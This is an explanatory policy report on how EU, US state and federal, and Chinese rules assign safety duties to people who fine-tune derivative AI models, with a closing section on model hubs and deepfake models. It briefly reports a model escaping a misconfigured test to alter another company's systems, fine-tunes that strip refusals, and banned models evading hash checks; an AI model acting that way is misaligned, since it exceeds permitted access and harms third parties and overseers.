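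### What the new provider has to do

For most models, a fine-tuned version that counts as new requires paperwork but not a safety assessment. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative inside it. The documentation has to describe how the provider tested the model and the results, but these duties don't prescribe specific safety tests or a pass mark.

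A downstream modifier's duties cover only the modification. A company that trained Meta's model on another 5 trillion tokens would have to describe those tokens, but not the 15 trillion that Meta used.

The Act's rules for models require a thorough safety assessment of a derivative only when the original model has systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which includes Meta's largest Llama 3 model at 3.8 × 10^25. Anyone who modifies such a model enough to become the provider of the new one must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the new model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. For documentation, copyright and training data, the guidelines explicitly limit the new provider's duties to the modification. They don't state the same limit for the safety duties, so it is uncertain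 how much of the original developer's safety work the new provider could reuse.

The Commission treats everything an upstream developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the compute threshold never applies to the original provider. Meta could fine-tune, merge or quantise a Llama model, or double its training, without creating a new model in the Commission's view. But Meta's duties never lapse. It has to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use.

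Fine-tuning through an online service falls between these two cases, since the customer supplies the data while the company running the service may keep the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Open-source models and volunteers

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write either set of documentation or appoint an EU representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because open weights reveal little about what went into them. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

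To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The provider can't charge for access, though it can sell optional support. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so a list of prohibited uses like the one in Google's Gemma licence would not necessarily rule out the exemption.

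Volunteers may be more affected by another part of the definition, which covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market, but it doesn't explain when an unpaid person's upload counts as commercial. The answer might matter to a well-funded volunteer group that trains on trillions of tokens, but not to a hobbyist whose fine-tune is 500,000 times too small to count as a new model.

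The Commission treats even a private model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. A bank that screens customers with an unpublished model could therefore be a provider if its modification of the model was large enough.

### High-risk uses

Suppose a startup fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of old job applications and sells the result as a tool for ranking candidates. The startup is not the provider of a new general-purpose model, but it is the provider of a high-risk AI system, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with areas such as education, credit and law enforcement. It will have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. Before it sells the tool, it will also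 need a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's 2021 estimate of the cost, up to about €14,500 for an average system, would apply even though the fine-tuning cost $4.

A company can take on these duties without fine-tuning a model. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few applicants through ChatGPT as a first screen. In their reading of the Act, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given a general tool a high-risk purpose. This is so even if a person checks the results or the rest of the hiring process uses no AI.

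Recruitment tools that run on the same weights could differ in whether they are high-risk. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, while one that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advert is not. Software that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could be exempt, but not software that chooses the qualifications.

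Under the draft guidance, the Commission would also treat high-risk uses as part of a general assistant's purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude those uses. A startup that sells a general chatbot therefore has good reason to exclude high-risk uses, such as hiring, in its terms of use.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sold a platform of chatbots based on GPT-4, which it had adapted with prompts and retrieved documents. The company excluded high-risk uses through its policy and technical limits, and concluded that it was neither the provider of a high-risk system nor the provider of a new model.

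### Changing a system that is already high-risk

Someone who modifies another company's high-risk system can also take over as its provider if the modification is "substantial". The Act defines this as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Hacker and Holweg think fine-tuning on new data can qualify if it significantly changes the system's behavior or risks.

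A company that retrains its own high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment if the retraining is a substantial modification. A hiring startup that trained 40 versions a year, as the health chatbot startup does, would want to describe its planned retraining in the first assessment. But it could specify what data it will add without showing how that data will change the system. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique that can reliably put an upper limit, in advance, on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon.

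New providers will be able to demand help from the company whose system they changed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the first provider to hand over the necessary technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The first provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many companies will probably do so, since the statement is easy to make.

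The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it. The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule means that a startup that builds a hiring tool on Qwen needs an agreement with Alibaba about information and technical access, and either company could be fined without one. A five-person company may struggle to get such an agreement from a developer whose model it downloaded for free.

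### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring and other listed uses from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the start because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, confirms that the schedule for general-purpose models did not change.

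| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including modifiers who become providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
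| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The startup with the health chatbot has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties, if the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Medical-device law applies in the meantime.

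Systems that are on the market before their deadline don't have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. This exemption gives a startup that makes hiring tools a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid changing its model. The startup could save money by skipping a fine-tune that might count as a significant change, even if it would make the tool fairer or more accurate. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on new data is a change of design.

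The ban on sexual images, in force since 2 December 2026, applies directly to some derivative models. It covers systems whose purpose is to make such images, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce them without "significant technical modification". If an image model needs heavy fine-tuning before it will make such images, the ban is more likely to apply to the fine-tuner's system than to the original developer's.

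### Is compute a good trigger?

Compute is easy to calculate, and it gives most modifiers a clear answer without legal advice or testing. However, it doesn't measure how much a model's behavior changes. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a single pass through a small public dataset made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less safe, but a run of that size is far below the threshold. A company could also exceed the threshold by training a model on trillions of tokens much like those it had already seen, and barely change its behavior. The European Commission expects a run that large to change a model significantly, but its guidelines cite no experiment that supports setting the threshold at one third rather than a tenth or a half.

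However, the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb and significant change as the core test. A short fine-tune that taught a model dangerous virology skills could therefore count as significant, because it would change the model's capabilities. Removing a model's refusals fits the test less well. A small chat model that stops refusing has the same abilities as before, and systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models. Even if the Commission counted the change as significant, a developer who modified a model without systemic risk would have to provide documentation, not a safety assessment.

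Endal and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, add that modifiers may struggle to estimate how much compute was used to train the original model without the upstream developer's help. They also point out that someone who modified an old model after August 2025 could have duties at once, even though the model's original developer has until August 2027 to comply. They still consider the duties manageable, since companies need most of the documentation anyway. That is plausible, but they give no cost figures, and neither of the two companies they describe had changed a model's weights.

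### Two alternatives to a pure compute test

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier considers the possible effects of the change and assesses whether it adds a risk or makes an existing one worse. Hacker and Holweg draw on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

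Their best argument for a risk-based test is that it would close a gap in responsibility. Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a very capable model on posts from a hate forum. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system merely because it is hateful. Unless the organisation becomes a provider, nobody has to evaluate the new model. A risk-based test would cover this case even if the fine-tuning used very little compute.

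The test would work less well for accidental damage. Someone who trains a model on harmless instructions may have no reason to suspect that it will refuse fewer harmful requests, so a review of foreseeable consequences could miss the problem that Qi and colleagues found. The modifier also does the review and has an interest in a reassuring answer. The test's scope is uncertain too. Endal and colleagues say that Hacker and Holweg treat fine-tuning as a substantial modification, but Hacker and Holweg write of "certain types" of fine-tuning. If most fine-tunes counted as substantial modifications, the test could cover a large part of the roughly 100,000 derivatives that people publish each year.

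Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring the change in behaviour itself. Their study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not represent the Commission's position. One approach is to test the original and modified models and compare their ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal more than comparing scores, because two models that each get 80% of questions right may fail on different ones. The other approach, which is faster and cheaper, is to predict the change from facts about the modification, such as the method, the compute and the amount of data.

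Measuring changes in behaviour directly avoids the main objection to using compute, but the modifier would have to do much of the testing involved in an assessment just to find out whether one is needed. A smaller test would take less work but could easily miss a modest fall in refusals. A model's behaviour may also change greatly without becoming less safe, for example when it learns to write good Latvian.

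Predictions that take little compute would make the testing unnecessary, but researchers first need to show that they work, and Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to check. Han and Takahashi's results are discouraging, since the distance between a derivative's weights and the original's did not reliably identify the models that had become less safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues also set no threshold for either approach, because they regard that as a decision for policymakers. Until someone sets one, a startup can't use the framework to find out whether it has a new model.

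### Liability for harm

The AI Act governs what a modifier does before and during use of a model, while product liability law determines who pays if the product hurts someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

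Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the directive and may be liable for its defects. They propose using one definition for both laws, so that someone would become a new manufacturer whenever, and only when, they become a new provider under the AI Act. This would make the law easier to follow. But the European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. A startup whose fine-tune used less than a third of the original compute therefore can't assume that this protects it from claims.

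The directive's own test depends more on risk. Where product-safety rules don't settle the matter, a modification can be substantial if it changes a product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A $4 fine-tune that led the health chatbot to recommend wrong doses might qualify. Courts have not yet decided how this test applies to fine-tuned models.

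In a dispute, the startup and the upstream developer would each have reason to blame the other. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that someone can run the same prompts through it and the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model recommends the wrong dose, the fault probably lies in the fine-tuning or in how the startup used the model. Each model would need to answer each prompt several times, since answers vary between runs.

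Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance for small companies but leave their liability in place. Volunteers are better protected, because the directive does not cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds a volunteer's fine-tune into a product it sells can be liable for the fine-tune's defects.

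## What do the United States and China require of derivatives?

Under the main American laws on AI safety, a startup can release a small fine-tune of a model without assessing its safety. California and New York regulate only the developers of the largest models, and the federal government's safety review is voluntary. China comes closer to requiring fresh assessments, because a company that offers the public a chatbot built on a fine-tuned model may first have to test it and file the results with the authorities.

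### Who would have answered for a derivative under SB 1047?

The dispute over derivatives became public with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to prevent disasters such as a biological attack, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. The April version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any others likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute.

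That version defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or a model combined with other software. Its main duties applied only to developers of covered models that were not derivatives, and its definitions set no amount of fine-tuning at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. A company could have spent $50 million retraining an open model, and the original developer would have remained responsible for the risks.

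The original developer also had to account for how others might modify the model. A dangerous ability counted against the model even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

The version that the California Legislature passed in late August made the largest fine-tuners responsible for their models. To be covered, an original model now had to cost more than $100 million to train and use more than 10^26 FLOP. A fine-tuned version of such a model also became a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then had the same duties as any other developer of a covered model.

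Very few fine-tuners could have reached that threshold. It is about 79% of the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, and more than 60 million times the compute of the $4 training job. Meta's model was too small for the bill to cover, so its derivatives would not have been covered either.

The $10 million condition would have made little difference at current prices. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% of that speed and Together AI's price of $5.49 an hour, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $114 million. Prices would have to fall more than tenfold before a run of that size cost less than $10 million.

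The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means a fine-tune that cost $10 million or less was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless someone combined it with other software. The drafters probably meant to leave these cheaper fine-tunes with the original developer, because the bill required that developer to test for the risks of later modifications.

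SB 1047 required the original developer to write a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster, and barred it from releasing the model if they did. The developer also had to send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A derivative did not need a separate compliance statement if the developer had already submitted one for the original model. The bill therefore relied mainly on one assessment by the original developer to cover derivatives made by others.

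### The objections and the veto

Open-source groups objected that nobody could do such an assessment properly. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter criticising the requirement to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, especially for derivatives. They compared a model to a word processor, whose developer can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

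The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, made a similar argument in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which addressed an early version of the bill. The Alliance said that other people's fine-tuning could introduce almost anything into a model. It also objected to requiring developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, since developers have no control over copies that people have downloaded.

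The Alliance thought the duties on large companies would hurt small ones. Large developers might stop releasing their weights because of the cost of compliance, leaving startups with nothing to fine-tune. The worry is reasonable, but in its statement the Alliance gives no estimate of how many developers would have stopped, and it acknowledges that no open model had yet reached 10^26 FLOP.

Wiener had written in an open letter that open sourcing had long driven innovation and security in software. Changes to the bill addressed critics' concerns more concretely. The final version limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls, so developers would not have to shut down copies that others had downloaded. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. It also replaced a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member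 board that included a seat for the open-source community.

SB 1047 still required developers to test for the risks of derivatives, and objectors had a good technical argument against that duty. As Pacchiardi and colleagues found, no known technique can reliably limit in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model. But a developer can take reasonable care without predicting every result. For example, it can fine-tune its own model on virology or hacking data before release and see what the model learns to do. The word-processor comparison also leaves out the bill's narrow scope, since SB 1047 dealt only with disasters and excluded harms from information people could readily find elsewhere.

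Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

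Newsom's reasons for the veto don't support exempting all derivatives, though the veto is sometimes taken as a victory for people who fine-tune models. Many small, specialised models are fine-tunes of larger ones. A law based on his objections might cover a small model fine-tuned to design viruses, but it would not cover the clinic's letter-sorter if that posed little risk to patients.

### California's SB 53

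Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom approved another of Wiener's bills, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It took effect in January 2026 and mostly requires developers to publish information. It has no separate category for derivatives, so what a downstream modifier must do depends on how the law defines a "frontier model" and its developer.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count is cumulative:

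total compute = original training + later fine-tuning + reinforcement learning + other material modifications.

A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then used 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would reach a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the model would count as a frontier model. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples was trained with about 1/140 of the compute needed to qualify, and fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens adds almost nothing.

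The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Deployment includes releasing the weights for other people to change. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Two large developers could therefore make the same change to similar models and disagree about whether it requires a new report.

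| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, with a way to contact the developer | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Every frontier developer |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
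| Publish and follow a safety framework | Revenue above $500 million |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results to the report | Revenue above $500 million |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Revenue above $500 million |

The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish the basic report but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. There are probably few such companies, because training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is expensive.

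### Does SB 53 cover someone who modifies another firm's model?

Suppose a company releases the weights of a model it trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the startup with the health chatbot spends $320 fine-tuning it. The new model seems to be a frontier model, because its total training compute is above 10^26 FLOP. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the required amount of compute to do so. The startup used only a tiny part of that amount, so on the most natural reading it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties.

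The law could be read more strictly. The compute count includes the original training run, and the law doesn't say that the same company must have done both the training and the fine-tuning. A regulator could therefore argue that the original compute counts toward the total of a company that only fine-tuned the model. But this reading would make every company that fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer, which seems to conflict with the California Legislature's finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

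Even under that reading, the startup would only have to publish the basic report for a substantial modification and report any critical incidents, and it could not be fined. A bank with revenue above $500 million that fine-tuned the same model would also need a safety framework, and it would have to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments if it deployed a substantially modified version to others.

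The natural reading also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, so the result would be a frontier model. But it would have no frontier developer, because neither company used more than 10^26 FLOP itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other factors, whether people can tell in advance that the law covers them.

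Incident reporting has a similar gap for open-weight models. One type of reportable incident is "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. An open licence normally allows people to modify the weights, so a harmful fine-tune might not count as unauthorized. The original developer would still have to report the harm if it met the law's definition of a catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident.

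### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have to register by that date. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's definitions almost word for word. It uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, cumulative count and undefined "substantially modified" trigger. It therefore also leaves unclear whether developers who modify another firm's model have duties, though the natural reading is again that they have none unless they use more than 10^26 FLOP themselves.

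New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* also prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. They must also pay a share of the costs.

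Chip Dispatch gives the maximum fines under New York's RAISE Act as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It describes the Act as covering companies with revenue above $500 million, but the Senate's text also applies basic transparency and incident reporting requirements to smaller frontier developers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This probably excludes few models offered online.

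### What is left for a small fine-tune?

Neither law requires anything from a startup that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. The startup needs no assessment, transparency report or registration, even if the fine-tuned model stops refusing harmful requests. The 10^26 threshold excludes this model far more decisively than the EU's one-third rule does, because both the original model and the fine-tuned version fall below it.

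Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), may apply to the startup. According to the official summary of SB 53, the existing law requires developers to publish documentation about training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. AB 2013 has no compute threshold and covers fine-tuning that materially changes a system's functionality or performance. The startup might therefore have to describe the medical conversations it trained on, but not whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

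This approach keeps the cost to small developers close to zero. It also means that the safety laws almost never cover accidental damage to a model's refusals, the best-documented risk of ordinary fine-tuning. The California Legislature recognised that smaller models might become dangerous, and found in SB 53 that they may need further legislation.

### The federal review

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on catastrophic risks from AI, and in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

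The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy and reports that the review concentrates on cybersecurity risks from leading American products, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies, which would leave the position of Chinese models unclear. If the exemption covers all open-weight models, as the first article suggests, the review applies to neither the base models nor their derivatives.

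In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its risks. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's misconfigured setup let the model reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly than the closed one.

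Opponents of including open-weight models reply that testing their safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove those safeguards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This doesn't show whether the answer would have worked.

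MacCarthy responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, or avoid the safeguards through distillation. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that hosts a closed model can still block unsafe fine-tunes, as OpenAI has done. Still, the fact that people can remove refusals is not a reason to skip tests of dangerous abilities, because the results are likely to apply to most derivatives and matter more when people can remove the safeguards.

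Dahlkamp and colleagues also say the government wants to avoid rules so heavy that the United States loses the technology race to China, and note that open models are less capable than the best American products. Reviewing only the most capable models would assign scarce testing staff to the models where new abilities appear first. But a less capable model that anyone can modify may do more harm than a stronger model behind a company's safeguards, so lower capability alone does not fully justify the exemption.

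Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a mandatory review, and quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. A ban would then stop law-abiding American companies from using a model, but it would not stop criminals abroad. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run models on large cloud services, which are within reach of American law, and that cooperation with China could address much of the remaining problem.

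Even a well-enforced ban would need a rule for derivatives. Someone could quantise or merge a banned model and upload it under another name, so a ban limited to the original file would be easy to evade. MacCarthy's proposal to make compliance a condition of US market access for "all AI models" would avoid that problem. But if "all" included derivatives, the government could face roughly 100,000 new ones a year. MacCarthy doesn't explain whether each would need its own review.

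### Could Congress override the states?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would also override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

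SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Pre-empting state safety laws would change little for a startup that makes small fine-tunes, because those laws don't apply to it. A federal duty of care could affect the startup much more if it covered downstream modifiers, because it might require reasonable precautions without setting a compute threshold.

### China's filing system

China regulates services offered to the public, not the publication of derivatives as such. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures focus on areas such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The Measures don't cover a company that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff, or a researcher who doesn't offer a service to the public.

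Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The process is simpler for an app that directly uses a model already on file, for example by sending requests to the model developer's servers. The app's operator registers with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

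Article 17 doesn't mention fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model has different weights from the filed model, so its operator can't easily claim to be using the filed model directly. If the health chatbot startup were in China and only added prompts and retrieved documents to a filed version of Qwen, registration would probably be enough. If it fine-tuned Qwen, it would normally need its own assessment and filing. This difference could encourage startups to rely on prompts even when fine-tuning would give patients better answers.

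TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment. The operator needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People must check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a similar sample of permitted ones. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

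Reading 1,000 answers at one minute each takes about 17 hours, so a startup with some funding can afford this part of the assessment. Checking the training data, preparing the documents and waiting for officials to review them could cost more.

By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones. The totals don't separate fine-tuned models from models trained from scratch. They also omit startups that gave up or never applied, so they can't show how much the system deters small companies. Surveys of applicants' costs and waiting times would be much better evidence.

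China's system is still the closest example of compulsory assessment for some fine-tuned models. But it falls far short of assessing every derivative, since someone can publish a model's weights without running a public service. Much of its testing also covers political and other prohibited content, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence that the system prevents the dangers that concern California.

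| Rule | Trigger | Responsible party | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million | The fine-tuner | Testing, safeguards and yearly outside audits |
| California SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified model with a total above 10^26 FLOP | Probably only a developer that used that much compute itself | Public report, with risk assessments if revenue exceeds $500 million |
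| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | Similar reports, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
| California Assembly Bill 2013 | Releasing a new or substantially modified generative AI system to the public | The developer, including a modifier | Documentation of training data |
| US federal review | An advanced model, reportedly excluding open-weight ones | The original developer | Voluntary testing |
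| China, filing | A public service that can influence opinion, including one built on a fine-tuned model | The service's operator | Security assessment and filing |
| China, registration | A public app that directly uses a filed model | The app's operator | Registration with the local regulator |

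## What would rules on derivatives mean for model marketplaces?

Most American and Chinese rules on AI models apply to whoever makes a model or runs a service with it. From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate the websites that let people download models. Its rule concerns labels in AI-generated images, video and audio and does not require safety assessments, but it makes marketplaces responsible for derivatives that other people upload. A law on safety assessments could do the same.

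Lawmakers have a practical reason to regulate hosts. A regulator would struggle to find thousands of hobbyists known only by screen names, but many of them upload to the same few sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also makes the moral argument that developers are responsible for creating harmful models, but the platforms that distribute them are mainly responsible for how easy they are to get.

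### What happens to an upload

To publish a model on an open hub, a maker uploads the weights and fills in a model page. The hub stores the files, adds the page to its search index and counts downloads. The maker can declare a licence, the training data and a base model, and the hub links the derivative to the base model if one is declared. Many makers declare very little. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found that makers had disclosed the training data for only 14% of them.

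Hugging Face also scans files for malware, because some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. These scans don't test the model's answers, so a model that has lost all its refusals passes as easily as the original.

Hubs can recognise a previously removed file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so anyone who quantises a banned model can get it past a list of banned hashes.

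After a model is published, moderation depends largely on users reporting it to the hub's staff, who decide whether to label it, restrict it or take it down. This works badly when the model's page has no information that users could object to. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that store image models for CivArchive, a site that helps people find models other hubs have removed. About 80% of the repositories had no model card or an empty one, and only 12% had Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some audiences.

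### Open hubs and curated catalogues

Anyone with an account can publish a model on an open hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which specialises in image models. Cloud companies choose the models in their own curated catalogues, such as Amazon Bedrock. A customer can usually fine-tune a model there for private use but can't add it to the public catalogue. The cloud company therefore decides whether to accept each model before the public sees it, while an open hub mostly decides whether to remove a model after it is published. A curated catalogue is much easier to police, but it would be unlikely to include a volunteer's fine-tune for a rare disease.

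Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven hubs. All seven prohibited or restricted models that imitate real people, but many of their other rules differed. For example, three restricted models for sexualised poses, while Civitai and Hugging Face did not. CivArchive, which mostly links to files on other sites, published no content policy.

Even a published policy can be hard to interpret. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and concludes that models of identifiable people probably broke this rule. A few months later, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that nothing in the policy explicitly forbade such models. Civitai's policy at the time prohibited suggestive images of real people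 but not the models that could make them.

### Do a host's rules make a difference?

The best evidence concerns deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images of real people. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Makers uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Most were adapters, and some makers needed only 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of training. Of about 2,000 deepfake models reviewed more closely, 96% targeted women.

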